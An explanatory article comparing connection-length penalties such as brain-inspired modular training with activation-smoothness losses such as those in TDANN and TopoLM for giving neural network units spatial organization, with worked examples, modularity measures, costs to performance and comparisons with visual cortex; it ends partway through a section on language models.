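# Penalizing connection length versus correlating nearby activations: two ways to organize a neural network in space

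## Why units have no location, and two ways to give them one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many simple units. Unlike neurons in a brain, which are each close to some neurons and far from others, the units of an ordinary artificial network have no location.

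The two main ways to give units a spatial layout during training are to penalize each connection for its length and to require nearby units to respond similarly. Some researchers use these methods to build networks whose working parts they can see and separate. Others want to explain why the visual cortex contains orderly maps.

### Units, weights and penalties

Each element of the network is a unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection, which may be negative), adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result is the unit's activation, which is its response to that input. Units come in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs to the next. For a network with a single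 layer between input and output, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole computation in one line:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ stands for the incoming weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ for its constant, $a_j$ for its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function. The output is a sum with one term per unit.

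Training starts from random weights. A task loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and the training algorithm repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers this number. To add a penalty is to add a second number, which measures something else the designer wants less of:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty influences training. At zero the penalty has no effect, and at a very large value training reduces the penalty even when that lowers accuracy. The two most familiar penalties apply to the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and it tends to drive weak weights all the way to zero. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, and it shrinks large weights most.

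### Swapping two units changes nothing

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, that receive two inputs and feed one output. A has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3, while B has incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weight −1. The units add no constants to their weighted sums, and they replace negative sums with zero. If both inputs equal 1, A has activation 1 and B has activation 2, so the output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1.

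If we list B first and A second, and each unit keeps all of its weights, the output is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1, which is still 1. The same holds for every other input, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. The outgoing weights have to move with the unit. If we swapped only the incoming weights, the output would be 5. Permutation symmetry means that reordering the units of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings, all of which compute the same function. For deeper networks, *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the rule that reordering the rows of the matrix leading into a layer requires reordering the columns of the next matrix to match.

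The L1 and L2 penalties do not favor one ordering of the units over another. In the example, they are 9 and 17 respectively, whichever unit comes first. Theiss and colleagues note that reordering also does not change which inputs produce similar patterns of response across the layer. Units 17 and 18 may be adjacent in the computer's memory, but nothing in training depends on that, so "nearby" has no meaning until somebody assigns positions. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks end up less modular than brains, but the symmetry alone does not prove it.

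Many vision networks are a partial exception, because their units have a rough location inherited from the image. Some respond to the upper left corner, and others to the centre. But Margalit, Lee and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* that standard networks have no other spatial structure within a layer. The many units that respond to the same spot are ordered as arbitrarily as those in the two-unit example.

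### Two ways to make distance matter

The anatomist Ramón y Cajal proposed that the shapes of neurons limit three things, which Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, list as cellular material, conduction delay and brain volume. A longer fibre increases all three. Budd and Kisvárday also argue that brains do not simply minimize wire, since a modest excess can speed up communication. Both methods are motivated by the benefits of short wiring. A length penalty discourages long connections directly, while the case for correlating nearby activations rests on a theory that short wiring gave the cortex its smooth maps.

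Both methods first give every unit in a layer a position on a sheet, which may be a line, a plane or a volume. They then add different terms to the task loss.

A length penalty adds up the strengths of all connections, each multiplied by the distance that the connection spans:

$$\text{length penalty} = \sum_{j,k} |w_{jk}| \, d_{jk}$$

Liu and colleagues use this sum in brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which also swaps the positions of units during training. Multiplying by $|w|$ has a physical interpretation. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, describe biological wiring cost as roughly the volume of the wires, length times cross-section, and connection strength stands in for thickness. Making the penalty proportional to distance is a choice, but real nervous systems offer some support for it. When *Combined topological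 and spatial constraints* fixed only the total wire length and the number of connections per node in a random model, the model's connections became rarer with distance much as the real ones do, especially in the mouse.

The length penalty breaks the symmetry of the two-unit layer. Suppose the two inputs are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, the units are at positions 0 and 1 on a second line one step above, and the output is one step above the units, over position 0. The length of a connection is its sideways distance plus one for the step up. With A at position 0 and B at position 1, the length penalty is 12. Swapping the units raises it to 15 but doesn't change the outputs, the L1 penalty or the L2 penalty. The first arrangement has the lower length penalty because it puts A's heavy connections on short routes. If the sideways distances shrink to zero, both arrangements have a length penalty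 of 9, which equals the L1 penalty.

A smoothness loss is low when the correlation between the activations of two units falls off with the distance between them. The correlation here is Pearson's. Present many inputs, note for each one how far unit $i$ and unit $j$ are above or below their own averages, multiply the two deviations, average the products, and divide by the two standard deviations. The result, $r_{ij}$, is 1 if the units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them and −1 if one rises in exact proportion as the other falls. Margalit and colleagues use the following loss for their topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), a model of the visual system:

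$$\text{smoothness loss} = 1 - \text{corr}\left(r_{ij}, \; \frac{1}{d_{ij}+1}\right)$$

This formula contains two correlations, one inside the other. Each pair of units has two numbers, the correlation of their activations and a closeness score that shrinks with distance. The outer correlation measures how well these two numbers agree across all pairs. The loss is 0 for perfect agreement and 2 for perfect disagreement.

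Suppose three units, K, L and M, sit one step apart on a line. The activations of K and L have a correlation of 0.9, and M has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them. In the order K, L, M the loss is 0.5. It cannot reach zero, because M is as close to L as K is. In the order K, M, L, which puts K and L at opposite ends, the loss is 2, the highest value possible. So this loss too can differ between arrangements that compute the same function.

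The length penalty depends only on the weights and positions, so it can be computed without running the network. The smoothness loss also depends on the inputs, because it is computed from activations. Suppose one unit responds to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones. Their activations may be strongly correlated on photographs of windows, where both kinds of edge appear together, but uncorrelated on photographs of tree trunks and horizons, even though the weights are the same. Margalit and colleagues therefore recompute the loss on every batch of images during training.

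The formulas also concern different pairs of units. In a network where signals only run forward, every connection joins one layer to the next, so the length penalty is a sum over pairs in different layers. The smoothness loss compares units within a layer, which have no connections to one another in such a network, and its formula has no term for connections.

### Structural modules and functional maps

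Advocates of the two methods tend to look for different results, either structural modules or functional maps. A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak or no connections to the rest. A functional map is a layout in which response preferences change gradually with position, as in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neighbouring neurons mostly prefer edges at similar angles.

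A network can have modules without having a spatial map of what its units respond to. For example, one group of units might recognize a digit on the left of the image and another a digit on the right, with no connections between the groups. If units from the two groups alternate along a line, the modules are still completely separate, but each unit responds to the opposite side of the image from its neighbors.

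A network can also have a map without modules. For example, 90 units in a row could prefer edges at 0 degrees, 2 degrees, and so on up to 178, with each unit taking input from the whole image and sending connections of equal strength to every unit in the next layer. The map would be very smooth, but no cut through the network would sever noticeably fewer connections than a random cut.

The usual measure for modules is graph modularity, written $Q$. Counting the connections between groups is not enough, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains, because putting every node in one big group brings the count to zero and reveals nothing. What matters is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. For connections of varying strength, *Modularity clustering is force-directed layout* (2008) describes $Q$ as the actual share of connection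 weight inside groups minus the expected share:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(|w_{ij}| - \frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

In this formula, $W$ is the total weight of all connections, ignoring sign and direction, $k_i$ is the total weight attached to unit $i$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a connection of strength 9 inside each pair and two connections of strength 1 between the pairs. The connections inside the pairs hold 18 of the 20 units of weight, or 0.9. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so $Q$ is 0.4. If the same units are instead grouped across the pairs, $Q$ is −0.4, so a reported $Q$ depends on the grouping that somebody chose or an algorithm found. The maximum $Q$ also depends on the number of groups. It is $1 - 1/g$ for $g$ equal groups, which is 0.5 for two.

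This formula includes neither the units' positions nor what the units do. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how much it matters that the formula leaves out what the units do. They built networks from two densely connected groups of 25 units, gave each group its own handwritten digit, and set a task in which the only information each group needed about the other's digit was whether it was odd or even. They then varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present, which determines the modularity, $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$.

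Even above $Q = 0.4$, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the groups specialized only weakly in their own digits. In an earlier version with groups of 100 units, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) found that two of its three measures of specialization began to rise only after $Q$ passed 0.49. These are toy networks, but they show that a high $Q$ does not guarantee a division of labour.

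For maps there is less agreement on a measure. Margalit and colleagues sort pairs of units by distance, take the average difference in preference at each distance, and compute a smoothness score:

$$S = \frac{\max(x) - x_0}{x_0}$$

Here $x_0$ is the difference between the nearest pairs and $\max(x)$ is the largest difference at any distance. (Their text calls $x$ a similarity, but the score rises with smoothness only if $x$ is a difference, which is also what their orientation curves plot.) A score of 0 means near neighbours are no more alike than any other pair. For preferred edge angle, macaque V1 scores 0.68, so the nearest neurons differ about 60 percent as much as the most dissimilar pairs. A model with random weights and random positions scores 0.03 to 0.04.

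*Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* scores maps of human visual cortex differently. It weights the differences between pairs of points by their distance along the cortical surface, so that a lower score means a smoother map, and compares the result with a shuffled baseline. All 15 object properties it tested, including animacy and size, gave smoother maps than the baseline. Scores from the two methods are not comparable, and neither method uses the connection weights.

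## The case for charging connections by their length

To solve a task, some units in a network have to pass information to each other and others do not, and the designer usually cannot tell in advance which are which. If training penalizes every connection, and longer ones more heavily, it keeps a long connection only where that connection lowers the task loss enough to offset its penalty. Units that depend on each other should then end up close together, and the remaining connections should fade. Liu and colleagues contrast this approach with most earlier work on modular networks, in which the designer builds in the modules by hand and so has to know beforehand how the task divides.

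### How a preference for short connections divides a task

Different regions of the adult brain do different jobs, but evidence from newborns had raised doubts about whether their brains are divided in the same way. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) considered the possibility that some of this division arises during development. In earlier work with Barto, they had designed learning systems that discover modular structure present in the environment. In the 1992 paper, they instead placed the cause of modularity inside the learner, as a simple bias toward short-range connections, and simulated its effects.

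The simulated systems tended to break tasks into subtasks. Where the networks contained loops, the bias tended to make the activity of one subsystem independent of the others. Each unit came to receive input from a small region and send output to a small region. The systems also developed features that researchers usually associate with topographic maps, even though this early study used no term that compared the activations of neighbours.

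A small calculation shows why penalizing connection length can divide a task. Suppose a network must identify an object in a picture and locate it. The "what" output is at position 0 on a line and the "where" output at position 1, with one hidden unit directly above each. The length of a connection is its sideways distance plus 0.1 for the step between layers, and every connection has strength 1.

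If each hidden unit feeds both outputs, the length penalty on the four connections is 2.4. If each feeds only the output directly below it, the length penalty falls to 0.2. The L1 penalty falls only from 4 to 2, and it would also be 2 if each unit fed only the output at the opposite end, although the length penalty would then be 2.2. The length penalty has this advantage over L1 only when the outputs are far apart. If both outputs are at position 0, connecting each hidden unit only to its own output reduces the length penalty from 2.4 to 1.2, the same proportional reduction as L1.

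Sometimes one shared unit has a lower total penalty than two specialist units. If "what" and "where" both need the same feature of the image, two specialists would each have to compute it, which would add the penalty for a second set of incoming connections. Output connections add 1.2 for one shared unit and 0.2 for two copies, so sharing gives the lower total whenever the second set of incoming connections would add more than 1. The same penalty on length can therefore produce separate modules or a shared part, depending on the task.

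### How BIMT sets the price

In the simplest form of BIMT, each layer is a row of evenly spaced units, and the rows lie one above another at a distance $y_*$. If $x$ is a unit's position as a fraction of the way along its row, its connection to a unit at $x'$ in the next row has the length

$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

The number $A$ is the width of the network. Liu and colleagues add the sideways and forward distances instead of measuring along a straight line, though they note that other measures of distance would also work. They put this distance into the length penalty and also charge for each unit's constant $b$, as if it were a connection of length $y_*$:

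$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\left(\sum d\,|w| + y_* \sum |b|\right)$$

As in the earlier two-unit example, removing the sideways distances (here by setting $A = 0$) leaves a plain L1 penalty. Any difference between BIMT and L1 at the same strength therefore comes from those distances and the swaps BIMT makes every few hundred steps.

The slope of this penalty explains what it does to individual connections. However small a weight is, the penalty pushes it toward zero at the constant rate $\lambda d$. Once training has settled, a connection can keep a nonzero weight only if

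$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{task loss}}{\partial w}\right| = \lambda d$$

For a connection of length $d$ to settle at a nonzero weight, making the weight slightly larger must reduce the task loss at the same rate as it adds to the penalty, which is $\lambda d$. If the task loss falls more slowly than that as the weight moves away from zero, the weight stays at zero. For the formula experiments, Liu and colleagues set the row width to $A = 2$ and the gap between layers to $y_* = 0.1$, so a connection straight down has length 0.1 and one across the whole row has length 2.1. The long connection must therefore reduce the task loss 21 times as fast to keep a nonzero weight. For handwritten digits and some other tasks they used a larger gap, $y_* = 0.5$, which lowers the ratio to 5.

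A network can keep a long connection even when length is penalized. Brains also keep a few long connections despite the resources they require, and *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) attributes this to what those connections contribute to the brain's function.

Liu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ during training. In the formula experiments it was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The network could start fitting the data under a weak penalty, lose most of its connections under a strong one and then adjust the remaining weights. On the digits they raised $\lambda$ in four stages, from 0.001 to 0.3, and never lowered it.

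### Formulas with a known structure

Tasks whose correct division is known make it easier to tell whether the resulting modules mean anything, so Liu and colleagues used formulas. They drew each input at random between −1 and 1, computed the outputs and trained small, fully connected networks to predict them.

The first task had two independent targets:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

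No input affects both. After training, the network had split into two parallel parts, one connected to $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other to $x_1$ and $x_3$. The training algorithm had no information that the inputs came in pairs, and the paired inputs are not numbered consecutively.

The second task had three overlapping targets: $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. A network could compute $x_1^2$ separately for each target, but the trained one had a layer with only three active units, one for each square, and computed all the targets from them. This is the shared-feature case from the calculation above.

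The third target was a distance between two points:

$$y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$$

The natural way to compute the square root of a sum is to find the sum first and then take the root. The trained network had a layer with a single active unit, whose activation rose and fell closely with the sum. When Liu and colleagues plotted the output against this activation, the curve was close to a square root.

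The networks had so few connections left that what they had learned could also be written out by hand as formulas a person can read. In the first task, for example, the network approximated $x^2$ as $-1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$, where $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. This gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ but only 0.83 at $x = -1$, when both should be 1.

Much of this evidence consists of drawings of the networks. Liu and colleagues draw each connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, and point out that the networks look sparse because the eye misses very thin lines. The fits and the plots of single units are stronger evidence than the drawings.

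Chance also strongly affects the layout. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and its connections formed a tree with three branches. Repeating the training with random noise of about one millionth added to the starting weights produced a noticeably different tree, with its modules in mostly the same places but different connections near the output. Other random starts gave trees that differed in their details, usually with an odd number of branches. In these experiments, the task seems to determine the general shape of the solution, while small random differences early in training determine much of the rest.

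### What the penalty costs in performance

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with ordinary training on eight tasks. For the losses, lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared squares | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
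| Addition with remainder | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from an example | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They call the drops modest, which is fair in absolute terms. The loss on the distance formula rose almost elevenfold to 0.0013, but that still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.036 on values between 0 and 2.8. The half-point drop on MNIST is larger than it looks, because it means 200 mistakes per 10,000 images instead of 150. An ordinary network already solved the other three tasks perfectly, so although they showed no loss of accuracy, a small harm to accuracy would be hard to detect on them.

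The cost was higher in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to move around small grids. In two of the tasks, one flat and one three-dimensional, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third it had to go to the correct one of two keys. They adapted the BIMT penalty by taking a logarithm, which makes it relatively cheaper to have one strong connection than two weak ones:

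$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum \log\big((d - d_s)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

The constant $d_s$ is 0.95, slightly less than the shortest possible length of 1. Subtracting it increases the relative differences in length. The longest connections are only about 1.4 times as long as the shortest, but with the subtraction, the penalty on a weak connection is about nine times as large at the longest length as at the shortest.

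As the penalty grew stronger, the networks separated into modules for different directions of movement, such as left–right and up–down. At the strength where these modules first appeared, the average reward fell by 11.4 percent on the flat obstacle task, 12.5 percent on the three-dimensional one and 0.8 percent on the key task. Training took 17 percent longer. The networks also had 89 to 96.5 percent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

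The results on the obstacle tasks may explain some of the lost reward. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, until they used only the goal's. The penalty had changed what the networks computed as well as where they computed it. In the key task, by contrast, both modules kept using the target key's identity at every penalty strength tested, because neither could choose the right direction without it.

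A length penalty can also improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle, allowed fewer than 10 percent of the possible connections between them, and trained the networks to recognize digits, hand gestures and human activities. Accuracy was higher when they controlled wiring cost. As they increased the penalty strength from 0.00001 to 0.01 on the activity task, accuracy sometimes rose at first, then levelled off, and fell once the penalty became too strong.

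Zhang and colleagues' baseline was another sparse network, though, and their training method also made new connections more likely to be short when it replaced weak ones. They think some of the gain comes from the same mechanisms that make L1 and L2 useful, such as discouraging a network from memorizing its training examples. They also found improvements over L1 and L2, so distance seems to add something. Whether the penalty raises or lowers accuracy probably depends on the task, the strength of the penalty and how sparse the network was to begin with.

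### Does the length matter, or only the price?

L1 regularization also penalizes connections, and it needs no coordinates. Perhaps any penalty on connections makes a network modular, whether or not it depends on their length.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) gives evidence for charging connections by their length. In its simulations, networks evolved to be more modular when they were selected for both performance and low connection cost, with cost based on length, than when they were selected for performance alone. But networks also became more modular when the cost was just the number of connections. The same happened when the cost was based on length but the positions of the inputs were scrambled, so that inputs for different modules were no longer separated. Modularity $Q$ was then 0.35, not significantly different from its value with the inputs in order.

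Liu and colleagues compared L1 and BIMT on one small problem, in which the network had to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$, two outputs that use the same two products. L1 alone produced a fairly sparse network with no clear modules. BIMT produced two parallel modules and fitted the test data better than L1, though slightly worse than training with no penalty. Dropping either distance or swaps from BIMT gave results in between.

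The reinforcement-learning experiments help reconcile these findings. Soligo and colleagues measured a module's isolation, which is the share of its connection weight that stays inside it, and compared networks that earned similar rewards. Penalizing connections by length and moving units to better positions both increased isolation, but less so as the penalty grew stronger. They argue that when connections are scarce enough, the surviving pathways separate regardless of where the units are. If so, distance matters most at moderate penalty strengths, where the networks still perform well.

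Penalizing connections by length also aligned the wiring of these small networks with their activity better than L1 did. Soligo and colleagues grouped the units a second time, by how strongly their activations were correlated, and checked how well these groups agreed with the modules in the weights. The length penalty improved the agreement, and stronger penalties improved it more, even though the penalty contains no term for activations. Moving units around did not improve the agreement.

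According to the 2016 study of human brain networks, short-range connections bias the usual tools for finding modules in brains. Since a length penalty fills a network with short connections, part of a high modularity score may reflect the geometry rather than a division of the task. Tests of what each module does are therefore more informative than the score alone.

### Larger networks

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it had only two layers and represented each item with 32 numbers. It had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply that slope to a new input. They left open whether BIMT would work on a language model, and whether fine-tuning an existing language model with BIMT would make it easier to interpret.

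*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether BIMT helps automated circuit discovery, a search for the few units responsible for a particular behaviour. The method copies activations one at a time from a run on one input into a run on another and checks which of them change the output. The search should be easier if BIMT has already gathered the relevant units together. Nainani reports that BIMT led to better and sparser circuits in less time than the alternatives, which included L1 alone. Although the work was motivated by language models, the network was again a small digit classifier, and the behaviour was detecting closed loops, the main difference between a 3 and an 8.

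Soligo and colleagues found a more concrete use for a readable network in the video game Pong. A network trained with the length penalty could earn a perfect score with just 37 parameters. The diagram of its connections showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, a weakness that other researchers had already found in Pong players. The opponent in training always followed the ball, so its paddle showed where the ball was, but the strategy would have failed against a different opponent. When Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, its performance dropped only slightly. They too left more complex tasks and other architectures for later work.

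Newer studies have mostly varied the geometry. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), the units move during training, and the distance between two units determines how long a signal takes to travel between them. The length penalty divides each distance by the current average, so rescaling the whole layout does not change the penalty's overall strength. The penalty acts only on the weights and does not pull units together. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) compares recurrent networks whose units have the coordinates of real neurons with networks whose units lie on an artificial grid.

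*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) uses a hard limit on connection length instead of a penalty. Units in adjacent layers can connect only if they lie within a fixed radius of each other. Training moves the units to reduce the prediction loss, so connections can appear or disappear as units move into or out of range. This is similar to a length penalty, except that it rules out all long connections, even useful ones.

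As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a language model with a length penalty. The penalty would probably be easy to compute, since it needs only one distance for each weight. It is harder to predict how much performance a large model would lose, because the drop in small networks ranges from nothing to an eighth of the reward. Neighbouring units would also be much closer together in a wide layer. With $A = 2$, neighbours in a row of 32 units are about 0.06 apart, but in a row of 10,000 they are 0.0002 apart, so swapping them would barely change the penalty. BIMT with these settings might sort such a layer into broad regions while leaving the order within each region almost arbitrary.

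## The case for making neighbouring units respond alike

A smoothness loss directly compares the responses of neighbouring units, so it also affects their fine-scale arrangement, which a length penalty leaves almost arbitrary in a wide layer. Researchers have applied it to larger networks, including language models and a model that handles video, sound and text.

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, in areas that serve vision, hearing, touch and navigation. Earlier models of this arrangement mostly dealt with one area at a time, and many used features chosen by hand. Margalit and colleagues wanted a single rule that would produce the arrangement in several areas while the network learned its own features from photographs. They proposed that the visual system balances two goals: learning a representation of images that is useful for many tasks, and keeping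 responses smooth across the cortical surface. They defend smoothness as an indirect way to keep wiring short.

They also had a practical reason to work with responses instead of connections. Most image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every location in the image. Changing the incoming weights of one unit therefore changes those of many distant units too, which makes it hard to shorten connections one by one.

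### Absolute and relative agreement

Margalit and colleagues compared two smoothness losses. Both use the correlation $r_{ij}$ and the closeness score $D_{ij} = 1/(d_{ij}+1)$ of each pair of units. The absolute loss, which comes from an earlier version of the model, is the average gap between the two numbers over all $P$ pairs:

$$SL_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i<j} |r_{ij} - D_{ij}|$$

The relative loss, introduced at the start, is $1 - \text{corr}(r, D)$. It is low when closer pairs have higher correlations, whatever the actual values.

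The difference matters most on small sheets. TDANN has a separate sheet for each layer, sized to match the corresponding part of the human visual system, and the loss compares only units within the same small window of the sheet. In the earliest layers these windows are 47 micrometres wide. If $d$ is in millimetres, units at opposite corners of a window are only 0.066 apart, so their closeness score is 0.94. The absolute loss can then reach zero only if every pair in the window has a correlation of at least 0.94, which would make dozens of units near-copies of each other. In the last layers the windows are 31 millimetres wide and the scores go down to 0.02, so the same formula allows units far apart in a window to be almost uncorrelated. Margalit and colleagues found that on small sheets the absolute loss could reach its minimum only with pathologically high correlations.

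The relative loss avoids this because a correlation coefficient ignores the average and the spread of the numbers it compares. For small distances, $1/(d+1)$ is close to $1-d$, so the relative loss is close to $1 + \text{corr}(r, d)$. Correlations that fall steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 across a tiny window then score as well as correlations that fall from 1 to 0.94.

When Margalit and colleagues trained networks with the absolute loss instead, the maps got worse. In the layer they compare with the primary visual cortex (V1), the smoothness score for preferred edge angle fell from 0.71 to 0.40. In the layer they compare with higher visual cortex, the score for face preference fell from 0.44 to 0.13, and almost no patches remained. But both versions used the smoothness-loss weight that worked best for the relative version, so the absolute loss might do better with a weight tuned for it. The earlier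 model had used the absolute loss and produced clusters of category-selective units, in a late layer where distances are long.

### What TDANN reproduces

TDANN is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. Before training, Margalit and colleagues assigned fixed positions to the units in eight of its stages, from about 200,000 units in the earliest to 25,000 in the last.

For the task, Margalit and colleagues used SimCLR, which needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and different photographs differently. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They multiplied each layer's smoothness loss by 0.25 and trained five networks from different random starting weights.

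Accuracy was measured by training a simple classifier on each frozen network's outputs. The median was 43.9 percent with the smoothness loss and 48.5 percent without it. That is almost a tenth fewer correct answers, though the paper calls the accuracy "only slightly lower".

The map of preferred edge angles looks much like the one in V1. Its smoothness score ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across the five networks, compared with 0.68 in the macaque. Without the smoothness loss, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.39. Maps of preferred stripe width were also about as smooth as in the macaque.

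A harder test is the number of pinwheels, the points on the map where all the preferred angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. To compare maps of different sizes, Margalit and colleagues counted pinwheels per square whose side equals the distance over which the map repeats. TDANN had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per square, compared with about 3.1 in macaque V1 and 0.2 to 0.8 in networks without the smoothness loss.

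A smoother map is not always more like the brain. Margalit and colleagues also tested a self-organizing map. This older method repeatedly finds the unit that responds most strongly to an input, then adjusts that unit and its neighbours to respond more strongly to it. With hand-chosen features, the map's smoothness score was 0.92, well above the macaque's.

On one measure, the smoothness loss made the network less like V1. About 45 percent of neurons in macaque V1 respond to a narrow range of edge angles. The share of such units was 35 to 50 percent in networks without the smoothness loss, but only 20 to 31 percent in TDANN. Some of TDANN's smoothness may therefore come from having fewer sharply tuned units.

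For higher visual cortex, Margalit and colleagues compared the network with ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the human brain with patches that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, places or written words. They compared the network's responses to pictures from five categories with brain scans of eight people. The network developed patches similar to the human ones in number and size. Its face-selective units also tended to lie near its body-selective units, as in people. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect overlap, this pairing scored 0.63 to 0.71 in the network and 0.66 to 0.72 in people.

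Other details did not match. Face and place preferences overlapped much less in the network (0.14 to 0.26) than in people (0.40 to 0.45). The network also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked. Its face patches were on either side of a large central patch for places, an arrangement that does not occur in the brain.

Margalit and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 for the smoothness loss by comparing the maps with brain data, so the match is partly a fit rather than purely a prediction. But they had only one number to adjust, and weights between 0.1 and 0.25 gave good results on most measures in both layers. The maps were absent without the smoothness loss and broke down when its weight was too high.

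The weight of 0.25 also did best on a test that ignores position. Margalit and colleagues paired each unit with one voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a scan, and checked how well their responses to new images agreed. TDANN's units matched the voxels better than the other models' units did. When the researchers instead predicted neurons' responses from weighted combinations of many units, the smoothness loss made no difference, so it seems to change what single units respond to more than what the whole layer represents.

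The task matters as much as the smoothness loss. When Margalit and colleagues trained the network to categorize photographs instead of using SimCLR, the V1-like layer still developed a good map, with a smoothness score of 0.56 and almost the same density of pinwheels. But the later layer scored only 0.09 for face preference and had no patches. Networks trained on noise or simple artificial patterns also developed only the V1-like maps. So the claim that one rule explains both areas holds only for a network that learns a general representation from natural images.

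### Language models

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same idea to language. Their model is a transformer with 12 blocks, similar to the small version of GPT-2. Each block has an attention step, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. Each step has 784 outputs, which they placed on a 28 by 28 sheet. They halved the relative loss so that it runs from 0 to 1, gave it a weight of 2.5, and computed it in five randomly chosen windows per layer for every batch of text.

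They also randomly assigned units to positions separately in each layer. Without this step, the model lowered the smoothness loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

After training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model with the smoothness loss had a task loss of 3.075 on new text, against 2.966 for the same model without it. The smoothness loss therefore raised perplexity from 19.4 to 21.7, meaning the model was about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 21.7 equally likely options instead of 19.4.

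Results on other tests were mixed. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell an acceptable sentence from an unacceptable one, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.71. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the models received extra training, it rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the smoothness loss may have reduced overfitting on GLUE. They conclude that the layout causes virtually no loss in performance, which is hard to reconcile with the five-point drop on BLiMP.

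To find out whether the model had a map, they gave it verbs and nouns and calculated how much more strongly each unit responded to one than to the other. They then measured how similar neighbouring units were with a statistic called Moran's $I$:

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for unit $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $N$ units, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. $I$ is close to 1 for a very smooth map, close to 0 for a random one, and negative if neighbours tend to have opposite values. For example, on a large grid whose columns alternate between high and low values, each unit has two neighbours like itself and six unlike it (counting diagonals), so $I$ is −0.5.

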